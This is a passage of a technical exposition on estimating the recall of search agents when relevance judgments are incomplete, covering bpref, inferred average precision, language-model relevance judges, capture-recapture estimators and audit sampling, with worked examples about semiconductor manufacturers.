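Researchers who test search engines have designed several scores for ranked results that include unjudged documents. These scores can be compared on a small example in which a system returns five documents in this order: correct, unjudged, wrong, unjudged, correct. The key contains no other correct documents.

| Score | Treatment of the two unjudged documents | Result | Equivalent for an unordered list |
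|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision | Wrong | 0.70 | Count as wrong |
| Average precision on a condensed list | Removed | 0.83 | Drop |
| bpref | Ignored | 0.75 | None |
| Inferred average precision | Correct as often as a judged sample | 0.80 | Judge a random sample |
| Rank-biased precision with residual | Anything from wrong to correct | 0.53 to 0.84 | Report the range |

Average precision averages the precision at the position of each correct document in the key, counting zero for any that the system missed. Here it is the average of 1/1 and 2/5.

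**bpref.** Buckley and Voorhees (2004), in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, proposed a score based only on judged documents. For a key with R correct documents,

bpref = (1/R) × the sum, over the correct documents returned, of (1 − judged wrong documents ranked above it / R)

The count of wrong documents is capped at R, so no term falls below zero. In the example the terms are 1 and 1 − 1/2, which average 0.75. To test the score, Buckley and Voorhees deleted verdicts at random and compared the new ranking of systems with the original. The bpref rankings stayed essentially equivalent until only a quarter of the verdicts remained on the TREC-8 collection, and until half remained on a noisier collection of web pages. Average precision was less stable.

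Deleting judgments at random is a milder test than scoring a new agent. Buckley and Voorhees say that bpref is valid if, for a given system and rank, a document's chance of being judged doesn't depend on whether it is relevant. They warn that a good but novel system might break this condition by retrieving documents for different reasons than the systems in the pool. D may be such a system.

Bpref also needs a ranked list, and a list of companies usually has no meaningful order. It works poorly when lists differ in length, as they do here, where A returned 100 companies and C returned 40. Buckley and Voorhees left out systems that returned fewer than 95% of the documents allowed, because bpref depends on the number retrieved.

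The **condensed-list** method deletes the unjudged documents, moves the rest up to fill the gaps, and applies an ordinary score. In the example, the list becomes correct, wrong, correct, and average precision is the average of 1 and 2/3. For unranked results, this is the same as dropping unjudged items. *On the Robustness of Information Retrieval Metrics to Biased Relevance Assessments* (Sakai, 2009) notes that earlier studies had found condensed lists effective when verdicts were missing at random. When Sakai instead removed some of the systems from the pool, which is much closer to the case of a new agent, condensed lists were no longer reliably better than counting unjudged documents as wrong.

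**Inferred average precision.** Yilmaz and Aslam, in *Inferred AP*, start from a random experiment. Pick a correct document at random, pick a position at random from the top of the list down to that document, and record whether the document there is correct. The expected result is average precision. If assessors have judged only a random sample of the pool, the expected precision at a correct document in position k is

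1/k + (k − 1)/k × (share of the documents above k that are in the pool) × (share of the judged documents above k that are correct)

If both unjudged documents are in the pool, this gives the document in fifth place 1/5 + 4/5 × 1 × 1/2, or 0.6. Averaging that with the 1 for the first document gives 0.80. With 5% of the TREC-8 judgments, this method's typical error in estimating average precision was 0.046, compared with 0.197 for bpref.

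The method counts anything outside the pool as wrong. If the two unjudged documents were outside it, the result would be 0.70, the same as ordinary average precision. The formula therefore doesn't help score D's 30 companies, which are all outside the pool, but the same idea of estimating from a random sample still applies. The evaluator can judge a random 15 of the 30 and, if 9 are correct, estimate that 18 of the 30 are.

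**Rank-biased precision.** Moffat and Zobel (2008), in *Rank-biased precision for measurement of retrieval effectiveness*, introduced a score that imagines a reader who starts at the top and moves on to each next result with probability p:

rank-biased precision = (1 − p) × the sum of p^(rank − 1) over the correct documents

With p = 0.5, the five positions have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32. The two correct documents contribute 0.53, and the unjudged ones in second and fourth place could add up to 0.31. This possible addition is called the residual, and it can be large in practice. *RMITB at TREC COVID 2020* (2020) plots the lowest and highest possible scores for results from the first round of the coronavirus test, where assessors had judged few documents per system, and shows a wide gap on many topics.

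The residual is simple to calculate because the score doesn't depend on how many correct documents exist. Lu, Moffat and Culpepper note in *The Effect of Pooling and Evaluation Depth on IR Metrics* that uncertainty is difficult to measure for recall-based scores, which depend on that total. If every position in an unordered list has the same weight, the score and its residual give D's precision range of 58% to 95%.

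The rest of rank-biased precision does not suit the semiconductor request. Moffat and Zobel argue that recall is a poor measure of satisfaction because a user can't judge it. The customer who wants every manufacturer can't judge recall either, so they need somebody to measure it.

### Judging new items and rescoring old systems

Once the grader has accepted 18 of D's companies, the key holds 122, and every agent needs a new recall figure, as A did when C joined the pool:

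| Agent | Recall against 104 | Recall against 122 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 77% | 66% |
| B | 48% | 41% |
| C | 31% | 26% |
| D | 44% | 52% |

B and D swap places. If an evaluator rescored only D and kept the old figures for the others, A would still appear to lead by 25 points, but its actual lead is 13. Precision doesn't change for A, B or C, because the grader had already judged everything they returned.

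Sakai, Kando and colleagues (2009) reported a similar revision for a test at NTCIR. The first version of the answer key covered the top 30 documents from each system for every topic, and more for a few topics. The second covered the top 100 for every topic. The two versions gave mostly the same results, but some systems changed rank and some significance tests came out differently, so the organisers considered the extra judging worthwhile. Researchers who publish a recall figure should therefore state which version of the key they used.

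The new verdicts have to follow the old rules, including the cut-off date of 30 June. But graders' standards drift over time, and a new grader may read the rules differently. The evaluator can check for this by mixing 20 companies that already have verdicts into the new batch without telling the graders which ones they are.

The evaluator should judge the unjudged items from every agent in the comparison, or a random sample of the same proportion from each. If the evaluator rechecks only a favoured agent's apparent errors, some will turn out to be correct, and that agent's score will rise while the other agents' scores stay the same.

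Rescoring doesn't help if the new agent's developers have already seen the key. In the coronavirus test, teams could use the verdicts from one round to improve their systems for the next. *TREC-COVID* (2020) explains that the organisers therefore removed every document that already had a verdict for a topic before scoring the next round. For D, this would leave only the 30 unjudged companies. With this method, scores from different rounds aren't comparable, and they appear to fall as the earlier rounds use up the relevant documents.

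### Letting a model fill the gaps

People can't judge new items forever, so evaluators increasingly use language models to do it. Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*, tested how well this preserves the ranking of systems. They kept up to 256 human verdicts per question from a TREC test, filled in the rest in several ways, and compared the resulting rankings with the one based on human verdicts.

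| How the missing verdicts were filled | Correlation, precision or recall on the top 10 | Correlation, precision or recall on the top 50 |
|---|---|---|
| All counted as wrong | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Language models with a prompt | 0.75 to 0.90 | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| A small classifier trained for each question | 0.89 to 0.93 | 0.98 to 0.99 |

Precision and recall share a column because they rank the systems identically on a single question. Using any of the language models worked much better than counting unjudged documents as wrong. The classifiers did best, but each one learned from one person's judgments on one question and was useless for any other question.

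The semiconductor evaluator has up to 142 verdicts from the first three agents, within the range of 64 to 256 that Gienapp and colleagues tried. But about 73% of the judged companies are correct, whereas only about one in eight training documents was relevant in their tests with few verdicts. Nobody has shown that the method works with such a high share of correct items.

Newer results are less encouraging for precision and recall. *NormasTCU* (2026), a Brazilian Portuguese test collection, found model judgments usable for comparing systems on scores that reward putting the best documents first, but inadequate for precision and recall on the top 10. Specialised fields often have few relevant documents, so a few wrong judgments can change a system's rank. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) describes a large comparison by Upadhyay and colleagues in which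 model and human judgments ranked systems similarly overall, including on recall over the top 100, but agreed less on individual topics. Model judgments are therefore more reliable for an evaluator with 50 questions than for one with only the semiconductor request.

A model can rank systems correctly and still get their percentages wrong. The language models that Gienapp and colleagues tested accepted substantially more documents than people did, but the ranking stayed the same because the models were lenient towards all systems alike. When a model fills gaps for a new agent, only that agent benefits. Suppose 18 of D's 30 unjudged companies are correct, so its true precision is 80%, but a lenient model accepts 24. D's measured precision becomes 70/80, or 88%, and D appears more precise than B, whose 83% comes from a stricter human grader. The evaluator can avoid this by having the model judge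 all four agents' companies again, including those with human verdicts.

Gienapp and colleagues also warn of circularity, since the model that judges the results may be the one that produced them. *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2* (Xue and Xu, 2026), a fashion-search paper, came close to this circularity. It re-evaluated a public benchmark whose answer key usually marked only one image as correct for each query, even when the collection held many equivalent products. Xue and Xu pooled the top 10 results from every system and had Google's Gemma 4 model grade 102,494 query-image pairs. Gemma accepted 71,214, about 36 per query.

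The old answer key was too short. A competitor's model led Xue and Xu's model by 2.7 points of recall on that key and trailed it by 0.3 points on the new one. But Gemma 4, which judged the pairs for the new key, also wrote the search queries used to train Xue and Xu's model, so the judge and the model may have the same idea of a good match. Human verdicts on a few hundred of the pairs where the two systems differed would test the 0.3-point lead better than another 100,000 verdicts from Gemma 4.

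## Estimating missed items from the overlap between agents

Pooled recall treats the pool as the full set of correct items. An overlap estimate uses how often the agents found the same items to estimate how many items none of them found. If two agents working separately return nearly the same list, there may be little left to find. If their lists barely overlap, each has missed most of what the other found, and both have probably missed many other items. Biologists use the same reasoning, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations.

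### From fish to companies

Suppose a biologist nets 100 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. A week later the biologist nets 80 fish, and 20 of them are marked. If the marked fish have mixed with the others, about a quarter of all the fish in the lake are marked, so the lake holds about 400 fish.

With search agents, the first list does the marking. Agent A returned 80 correct companies. Agent B returned 50, of which 34 (68%) were also on A's list. If B's companies are a fair sample of all the correct ones, then A found about 68% of them all, and the total is 80/0.68, or 118. In general, if two searches find n1 and n2 correct items and share m of them,

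estimated total = n1 × n2 / m

This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. A variant by the statistician Douglas Chapman corrects it for small counts, and also gives a number when the lists share nothing:

estimated total = (n1 + 1) × (n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

| Lists compared | Correct companies | Shared | Lincoln-Petersen | Chapman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 80 and 50 | 34 | 118 | 117 |
| A and C | 80 and 32 | 20 | 128 | 126 |
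| B and C | 50 and 32 | 14 | 114 | 111 |

All of these estimates exceed the 104 companies in the pool. The estimate from B and C can be partly checked against A's list, which wasn't used to make it. B and C found 68 companies between them, so an estimated total of 114 implies that they missed 46. A found 36 companies that they missed, which is consistent with the estimate but doesn't show whether all three agents missed another 10 companies or another 100.

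Comparing A with the other two agents combined gives an estimated total of 80 × 68 / 44, or 124. Treating A's leave-one-out recall of 65% as its true recall and dividing 80 by it gives the same result. Leave-one-out recall therefore estimates true recall under the Lincoln-Petersen assumptions, and is inaccurate when those assumptions fail.

### Items found once and items found twice

With three or more searches, the evaluator can use the pattern of repeated finds. Three agents found 10 of the companies, two agents found 38, and a single agent found 56. The statistician Anne Chao proposed an estimate that uses only the last two numbers. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, give it in this form for k searches, where f1 is the number of items found exactly once and f2 the number found exactly twice:

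estimated total = items found + ((k − 1) / k) × f1² / (2 × f2)

For the three agents, the added term is 2/3 × 56² / 76, or 27.5, and the total is about 132. That would make the pool's recall 79% and A's 61%. The factor (k − 1)/k, here 2/3, matters when there are few searches, and without it the total would be 145.

The formula uses an idea that Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. They needed to know how common the rare code elements were, including those not yet seen in any intercepted message. The elements that had appeared once or twice helped them work this out, while those that had appeared many times did not.

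The same idea can be followed step by step for companies. Let a company's odds be its chance of being found by one search divided by its chance of being missed, so that a 40% chance means odds of 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. Suppose three searches work independently and each has the same chance of finding that company. Then

- the company turns up in exactly two searches (its odds) times as often as in exactly one, and
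- it turns up in exactly one search (3 × its odds) times as often as in none.

Adding these up over all companies gives two estimates. The odds of the 56 companies found once should add up to about 38, the number found twice, so they average 0.68. The odds of the companies that nobody found should add up to about 56/3, or 18.7. If the missed companies were as easy to find as those found once, there would be 18.7/0.68 = 27.5 of them. But they are probably harder to find, so each has lower odds and it takes more of them to add up to 18.7. Chao's estimate is therefore an estimate of the smallest likely total.

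Chao and Colwell show that the formula is nearly unbiased if the missed items are about as easy to find as the items found once. It doesn't matter how much the easy items vary in findability, because hardly any of them are found only once or never.

Their 95% interval for the running example is 118 to 159, which puts A's recall between 50% and 68%. The interval accounts only for chance variation in the counts. If many companies are far harder to find than the 56, the true total could be well above 159.

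Differences between the agents make the estimate too high. The derivation assumes that every agent has the same chance of finding a particular company, but A found more than twice as many as C. If all companies were equally findable and three independent agents found 65%, 41% and 26% of them, Chao's term would overstate the number missed by about 28%. For the real lists, this error counteracts the underestimate from hard-to-find companies, but the evaluator can't tell from the counts which is larger.

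### When the searches are not independent

The Lincoln-Petersen estimate requires two independent searches, meaning that a company on one list is as likely as any other to be on the second. The table shows what happens when the searches are not independent. The true number of correct items is 200 in every row.

| Situation | First search finds | Second search finds | Both find | Estimated total |
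|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each search finds half of the items at random | 100 | 100 | 50 | 200 |
| 100 items are easy (each search finds 80% of them) and 100 are hard (10%) | 90 | 90 | 65 | 125 |
| Each search finds 90% of the 100 items in its own specialty and 10% of the rest | 100 | 100 | 18 | 556 |
| No search can find 100 of the items, and each finds half of the others | 50 | 50 | 25 | 100 |

Easy-to-find items make the estimate too low because both searches find the same ones. This usually happens with search agents. A large manufacturer with an English website and a stock-exchange listing will be on every list, while a workshop with one page in Vietnamese will be on few or none. The problem is worse when agents share a search engine, because they all get the same top-ranked results.

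In the running example, C found 10 of the 34 companies that both A and B found (29%), and 10 of the 46 that A found and B missed (22%). The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but it is what we would expect if some companies are easier to find than others.

The estimate is too high when agents specialize in different parts of the subject. If one agent reads Malaysian trade directories and another reads Thai ones, their lists will share few items even if together they have found nearly everything. Estimating each country separately solves this. In the third row of the table, the first search finds 90 of the 100 items in its own specialty, the second finds 10 of them, and they share 9. The estimate for that specialty is 90 × 10 / 9, which is 100.

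In *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) describe earlier work in which they collected the citations inside mathematics textbooks twice, once by searching for labels and once by searching for names. Only 21% of the citations found by label also turned up by name, largely because an author who cites a theorem by its label has no need to name it as well.

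Failing to merge matching items also makes the estimate too high. If the software recognises only half of the 34 companies that A and B share, the estimate rises from 118 to 235. The matching found only 335 of Exa's 1,179 events among those from NewsCatcher's product. That overlap would imply about 17,000 events in total, nearly three times the pool, but nobody knows how many shared events the matching missed. Wrong items that the grader accepts also raise the estimate, because two agents seldom make the same mistake.

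Items that no search can find do not affect the counts, so the last row of the table would be the same without the 100 invisible items.

This makes strong agreement hard to interpret. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine attempts, by people and by language models, to pick out the relevant records for a literature review. Of the 316 records confirmed as eligible, 175 were kept by at least eight attempts and only seven by a single attempt, in each case by human screeners. By Good and Turing's reasoning, so few single finds suggest that little was missed. But records could be confirmed only if at least one of the four original screening procedures had passed them on, so any that all four missed can't be counted.

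### An upper limit on recall

Chang and Zhang replace independence with a weaker assumption, which gives them a limit instead of an estimate. They assume that the agents' finds are not negatively related, meaning that among the correct items all the other agents missed, an item that one agent found is at least as likely as the rest to be found by a second agent. This assumption allows some items to be easier to find than others and agents to share a search engine, but it excludes agents that specialize in different kinds of items.

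The calculation takes two agents at a time and sets aside everything that the remaining agents found. For A and C, it uses only companies that B missed:

| Companies that B missed | C found | C missed |
|---|---|---|
| **A found** | 10 | 36 |
| **A missed** | 8 | unknown |

C found 10 of the 46 companies in the top row, or 22%. If finds are not negatively related, C's rate in the bottom row is 22% at most. C found 8 companies there, so the row must hold at least 8/0.217, or 36.8, of which C missed at least 28.8. The general formula is

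minimum number missed = (found by the first only × found by the second only) / found by both

where the remaining agents missed everything that is counted. The same calculation gives 18 for A and B and 24 for B and C. An evaluator can also set one agent against the other two as a group, which gives between 17 and 24 here. Since every one of these minimums has to hold, the largest applies. At least 28.8 correct companies are missing from the pool, so the pool's recall is at most 104/132.8, or 78%, and A's is at most 60%.

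These limits assume the counts are exact, but 28.8 depends on two small counts. If two more companies had been on both A's and C's lists instead of on A's alone, the result would have been 34 × 8 / 12, or about 23. The largest of several uncertain estimates also tends to be too high by chance. An evaluator should therefore treat 60% as an approximate limit unless the counts are much larger.

Overlap between agents can set an upper limit on recall, but it cannot raise the lower limit, because the assumption allows for items that no agent can find. If three agents with the same search index returned exactly the same 80 companies, the formula would give zero missed companies and an upper limit of 100%, even if the agents had found only a tenth of the companies that exist.

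Chang and Zhang apply the method to their hypothetical conference. From the experts' verdicts alone, they could only place the share of acceptable papers that reached the experts between 13% and 100%. Suppose that, of the 120 accepted papers, each of three AI reviewers picked 30 that the other two missed, each pair picked 6 that the third missed, and all three picked the remaining 12. Then at least 30 × 30 / 6 = 150 acceptable papers never reached the experts, which narrows the range to between 13% and 44%.

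The ordinary Lincoln-Petersen estimate of missed papers would have been far too low here. Each reviewer picked 54 accepted papers and any two shared 18, which gives a total of 162 papers, with only 42 missed. Excluding the third reviewer's picks raises the estimate to 150 missed papers, because it removes the 12 papers that all three reviewers picked. Those 12 are easy cases that make the reviewers look more thorough than they are. Chao's formula also ignores them and gives the same estimate.

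The data can sometimes show that the independence assumption is wrong. Suppose the evaluator had a fixed list of candidates and only 20 of them lay outside the pool. The formula would still estimate 28.8 missed companies, which is impossible, so the agents' finds must be negatively related. This check isn't possible on the open web, which has no fixed list of candidates.

The estimate depends heavily on how strongly the two agents' results are related. The figure of 28.8 missed companies for A and C assumes that the agents are independent. If the odds that C finds a company are twice as high for companies that A found as for companies that A missed, the number doubles.

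| C's odds for companies that A found, relative to those A missed | Companies missed by all | Pool's recall | A's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as high | 14 | 88% | 68% |
| The same | 29 | 78% | 60% |
| Twice as high | 58 | 64% | 50% |
| Five times as high | 144 | 42% | 32% |

Every row fits the three lists equally well. A fourth list wouldn't show which row is right, because any estimate of the number of items that every list misses depends on an assumption. To choose between the rows, somebody has to judge items that no agent returned, for example in an audit sample.

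### What another agent would add

The number of items found once also helps in deciding whether to run another search. One more interchangeable agent can add at most 56/3, or about 19, new companies on average. This bound is the first half of Good and Turing's calculation. It makes weaker assumptions than Chao's formula, since the agents have to be interchangeable but not independent.

With odds of 0.68, each of the estimated 27.5 missed companies has a 40% chance of turning up in the next search, so a fourth agent of the same kind would add about 11. Chao and Colwell extend this calculation to several searches. Adding three agents would bring the pool to about 126 companies, or 95% of Chao's estimated total, and adding about six would bring it to 99%. If many of the missing companies are harder to find than assumed here, these figures are too optimistic.

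For the hypothetical conference, the cap is 90/3, so a fourth AI reviewer would find at most 30 of the 150 or more missing papers. The operator can conclude that adding one reviewer of the same kind won't fix the problem, even without knowing how many papers are missing.

### Tests on lists with a known length

Researchers have tested overlap estimates on lists whose length they already knew. In *Getting It All from the Crowd*, Trushkowsky, Kraska and colleagues (2012) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk one cent for each item they typed in, such as a US state, a member country of the United Nations or an ice cream flavour. The team applied several estimates and preferred a later one by Chao that also adjusts for some items being more popular than others.

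For the 50 states, the estimate was stable and close to the truth after 150 answers, while collecting all 50 names took an average of 225. For the 192 countries, the estimate was good on average over five runs, but it could be too high or too low in individual runs. Some workers typed in dozens of countries each, and because one person rarely repeats an answer, these long lists of new names made the total look larger than it was. In another run, more than 40% of the answers at times appeared to come from workers copying the same alphabetical list from the web, and the estimate was still 40 countries too low after 600 answers.

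Both problems also occur with search agents. Agent A's 80 distinct companies come from one search, so an evaluator who used a formula meant for 80 separate answers would get too high a total. Agents that all open the same trade directory are like the workers who copied one list.

The estimate for ice cream flavours never stabilised, because new flavours kept appearing. Trushkowsky and colleagues cite Good's 1953 warning that one can usually estimate only a lower bound on the number of species, since there may always be a great many extremely rare ones. Open-ended lists of companies are probably more like ice cream flavours than like states.

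The team predicted the number of new items in the next batch of answers more accurately than the total number of items. After 200 answers about countries, they predicted that the next 100 would contain 22.7 new names, and the actual figure was 22.8. For ice cream flavours, the same method predicted 18 new ones after 1,000 answers, when the actual number was 30. After 1,500 answers it again predicted 18, which was correct. An evaluator may therefore be able to predict how many new items the next search will find without knowing how many remain.

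*Non-Parametric Class Completeness Estimators for Collaborative Knowledge Graphs* (Luggen et al., 2019) applies the approach to Wikidata, a public database that volunteers maintain. It treats the volunteers' edits as repeated captures to estimate how complete Wikidata's lists are.

### Tests on software inspections

Software engineers face the same problem as the evaluator of a search agent when several people inspect a document for defects and someone must decide whether enough remain to justify another round. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) used inspections in which NASA professionals read requirements documents with known defects. One document, a 17-page specification for a cash machine, had 29 defects. The team formed every possible group of two inspectors, three inspectors and so on, and compared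 each group's estimate with the true number of defects.

The estimates were usually too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no method was accurate enough to use, and even the best one for groups of three was typically more than 27% too low. With four or five inspectors, methods that allowed some defects to be harder to find than others were typically off by 5% to 16%. Chao's estimates were the most accurate overall, but they were occasionally far too high, especially for small groups.

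Briand and colleagues recommend the jackknife, which estimates the number of missed items from how much the count falls when one search is left out. For k searches, its simplest version adds (k − 1)/k times the number of items found once to the total found. In the running example, this gives 104 + 37 = 141, compared with Chao's estimate of 132. A later review, *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, found that most evaluations also recommended the jackknife.

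These documents had fewer than 30 defects each, so chance played a larger part than it would with 104 companies. But having more companies doesn't remove the bias caused by some items being easier to find than others, and the running example has only three agents, below the study's minimum of four inspectors. The true total in the example is therefore more likely to be above 132 than below it.

Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that unmet assumptions made the estimates too low. Grouping the defects by how many inspectors had found them and estimating each group separately improved the results. The experiment used spelling and grammar mistakes in a text in place of real software defects.

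### Tests against a complete record

In November 2026, two studies compared overlap estimates with complete records made by software. Takamatsu and colleagues worked on the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis released that month, which has about 175,000 files. Volunteers who wanted to delete unused parts needed to know which files used which definitions. The compiled proof contains a complete record of this, and the team used that record as both the first search and the true answer. The second search was a program that looked for names in the text.

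On a sample of 1,000 files, the compiled record held 74,660 uses of definitions from other files. A simple text search returned 14,704 results, of which 12,025 were real, and the Lincoln-Petersen estimate was 1.22 times the true number. A more careful text search returned 38,572 results, of which 33,711 were real, and the estimate was 1.14 times the true number.

The two text searches found 16% and 45% of the real uses, but their recall did not affect the error. Takamatsu and colleagues point out that, by simple algebra, the estimate equals the true total divided by one list's precision when the other list is complete. A precision of 0.818 therefore gives an estimate 1.22 times the true total. If both lists were incomplete, as A's and B's are, dependence between them would add further error. Some uses are also never named in the text, so an estimate based on two text searches could not include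 them.

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested the method on incomplete records of AI agents' actions, defined as steps that change something or send data out. Two logs recorded the actions as they happened. The evaluator could also inspect the final state of the system, which shows some actions but not those that a later action undid or overwrote. A separate ledger kept the true count, which the estimate did not use.

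In the main experiment, Theodoro interrupted both logs at the same time for 15 to 45 seconds. Each run had between 316 and 353 actions, and on average 7% of them appeared in no record. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate treated the two logs together as one list and the final state as the other. It was typically off by 4 actions, while counting every recorded action fell short by 22. The 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs, mostly because of timing faults on the test laptop. Counting those as failures gives 269 of 300, or 90%.

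The result depended on also using the final state, which is a different kind of evidence from the logs. With the two logs alone, which had failed together, the interval contained the true number of actions in only 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimate was about 54 actions too low on average. Two search agents that use the same index can fail together in much the same way.

Four earlier experiments, in which Theodoro removed log records artificially, show how the estimate breaks down:

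| What went wrong | How often the 95% interval contained the truth | Comparison without the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Records matched by what they described, not by an exact identifier | 40% | 95% |
| The agent used a tool that ran many actions, which the logs recorded as one | 76% | 95% |
| The logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the final state did not show | 19% | 95% |
| The logs lost actions in blocks of 12 | 56% | 95% |

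In the third case, the intervals were barely wider than when the method worked, so nothing in the output indicated that it had failed. Widening the interval to allow for lost blocks fixed the problem in the fourth case.

From these results Theodoro draws six conditions. They concern logs, but each has a fairly close equivalent for lists of companies:

| Condition for the logs | Equivalent for search agents |
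|---|---|
| No trusted counter numbers every action | Nobody holds a complete list, since otherwise the evaluator should use it |
| Records of the same action can be linked exactly | Merging across lists makes few mistakes |
| At least two logs itemise every kind of action, and neither loses a batch as one | At least two agents can find every kind of company, and neither loses a whole group at once |
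| One record is of a different kind | One search uses different sources, such as company registers in place of a web index |
| That record shows the actions that the logs lost together as often as it shows the others | That search finds the companies that the similar agents all missed as easily as it finds the others |
| The interval allows for losses in blocks | The interval allows for companies going missing in groups, such as all those that publish only in Vietnamese |

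Suppose A and B use the same search engine and C works from company registers. Following Theodoro's method, the evaluator would combine A and B into one list of 96 companies and compare it with C's 32. The lists share 24 companies, so the estimated total is 96 × 32 / 24, or 128. The fifth condition requires C to be as likely to find companies that the search engine misses as it is to find famous ones. Small workshops may well be missing from both the search engine and the registers, and the true total would then be higher than 128. The evaluator has to judge this from how the registers are compiled, because the estimate would be 128 either way.

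## Estimating missed items from a random or independent sample

Overlap estimates depend on an assumption about how the agents' finds relate to one another. An audit sample doesn't. The evaluator draws items at random from everything that no agent returned, and the grader judges them under the usual rules. Then

estimated missed items = items outside the pool × correct items in the sample / items in the sample

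estimated recall = correct items the agent returned / (correct items in the pool + estimated missed items)

One audit serves every agent, because the missed items enter each agent's denominator in the same way.

In Chang and Zhang's hypothetical conference, the AI reviewers left 800 submissions unread by experts. Suppose the experts now read 192 of these, chosen at random, and would accept 36. The estimated number of missed papers is then 800 × 36 / 192, or 150. Adding the 120 papers already accepted gives a total of 270, so estimated recall is 120/270, or 44%.

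Chang and Zhang calculate that a sample of 192 papers is enough for the estimate of the missed share to fall within 5 percentage points of the truth 95% of the time. This comes from an exact calculation for a pile of 800 papers. A general inequality that works for a collection of any size gives a sample size of 473. Neither number depends on how many agents took part.

The 5-point margin is a share of all 1,000 submissions, or 50 papers either way. If the search missed between 100 and 200 papers, its recall is between 38% and 55%, so the margin on recall is considerably wider than 5 points.

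### When correct items are rare

The conference is an easy case, because about one in five of the unread papers was acceptable. Suppose instead that a million companies are missing from all three agents' lists, and the evaluator checks 3,000 of them at random and finds no semiconductor equipment manufacturer. The formula gives an estimate of zero missed companies and 100% recall for the pool.

That estimate is nearly worthless. If a share q of the unseen companies is correct, a sample of n contains none of them with probability (1 − q)^n. The largest q that still leaves a 5% chance of an empty sample is

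q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 3,000 companies this is one in a thousand, so the agents could have missed up to about 1,000 manufacturers. The pool holds 104 correct companies, so its recall could be as low as 104/1,104, or 9%.

Finding one correct company in the sample instead of none raises the estimated number of missed companies from 0 to 333 and lowers the pool's estimated recall from 100% to 24%. This estimate is too imprecise to be much help, because the 95% interval for the number missed runs from 8 to about 1,860, which puts recall between 5% and 93%.

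Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that no cleverer audit gets round this. To rule out m missed items when the agents have in fact missed none, a valid audit must inspect on the order of N/m of the N unseen items. This holds even if the auditor chooses each item in the light of earlier verdicts and has already judged the whole pool. For the million companies, the requirement looks like this:

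| Missed companies to rule out | Pool's recall is then above | Unseen companies to check, with none correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9% | 3,000 |
| 100 | 51% | 29,500 |
| 26 | 80% | 109,000 |
| 10 | 91% | 259,000 |

A person could reject most of these companies, such as bakeries and law firms, in ten seconds each, but checking 109,000 of them would still take about 300 hours.

Audit results are also easy to misread, because recall can be low even when few of the remaining items qualify. In the case where recall could be 9%, at most 0.1% of the remaining companies qualify. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari similarly warn that if 1% of a collection is relevant and an audit shows that missed items make up at most 0.5% of the collection, half of the relevant items could still be missing.

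The practical remedy is to narrow the set of unseen companies before sampling. Suppose the evaluator finds 5,000 unseen companies that official registers classify as makers of specialised machinery. If a random sample of 500 contained no qualifying companies, the evaluator could rule out more than about 30 misses among the 5,000, and the pool's recall would be at least 78%. This assumes that no qualifying company lies outside the 5,000, but the firm that describes itself as a precision engineering company may well have registered under another heading.

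### How lawyers sampled the documents they had not found

Decades ago, Blair and Maron had to run an audit to show that lawyers who insisted on 75% recall were getting about 20%. Relevant documents were rare in their study, making up less than 2% of the collection for most of the 51 requests they processed. In *STAIRS Redux*, a look back at the study, Blair (1996) gives a lower typical figure of 100 to 200 relevant documents among roughly 40,000.

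As a control, the team drew a random sample from the whole collection and found no missed relevant documents in it. This result isn't surprising even if the searches missed many relevant documents, though taken alone it would have suggested that they were perfect. If a request had 150 relevant documents and the search found 30, a random sample of 300 from the rest would contain none of the other 120 about 40% of the time.

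So the team sampled where misses were likely. Suppose a lawyer's final query required four terms. The team put documents with the first three terms but not the fourth in one pile, those with the first, second and fourth but not the third in another, and so on for every combination that kept at least one term and dropped at least one. This gave 14 piles that didn't overlap each other or the documents already found. The team also widened some queries with synonyms. It then drew random samples from the piles, and the lawyers judged them without knowing they weren't ordinary search results.

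Sampling from near-miss piles made the audit feasible, but a relevant document that used none of the lawyers' vocabulary could not appear in any pile. An evaluator of search agents can build similar piles. One might hold equipment makers with no known site in Southeast Asia, and another might hold machinery firms in Penang whose websites never mention chips.

Blair points out that evaluators have an incentive to search carelessly for missed documents, because finding fewer of them makes recall look higher. IBM, which sold the software, had claimed recall of 80–90% based on internal studies.

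Lawyers now call a random sample of the discarded documents an elusion test, because it estimates elusion, the share of those documents that are relevant. The law firm Sidley, summarising a patent dispute over neck-worn fans, quotes a definition of the discard pile, or "null set", that includes both documents that matched no search term and documents that reviewers read and rejected. Both belong in the sample. ACEDS, an association for specialists in this work, warns that sampling only the unread documents can misstate recall, since reviewers also reject relevant ones. Likewise, a company that agent B opened and wrongly dismissed counts as a miss, just like one it never saw.

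In that dispute, according to the court decision on FindLaw, one side's discard pile held 590,706 documents. A sample of 2,397 contained two relevant ones. The elusion rate was 0.08%, but that implies about 490 missed documents, with a 95% interval of about 60 to 1,800.

The same number of missed items lowers recall more when the search has found fewer correct ones. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR* gives an example in which reviewers find 4,000 relevant documents, then sample 1,078 of the discarded ones and find 3 more. This implies 60 to 810 misses and a recall of 83% to 99%, which the article considers good enough to defend in court. If a search had found only 104 companies, the same 60 to 810 misses would mean a recall of 11% to 63%.

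### Putting an interval around recall

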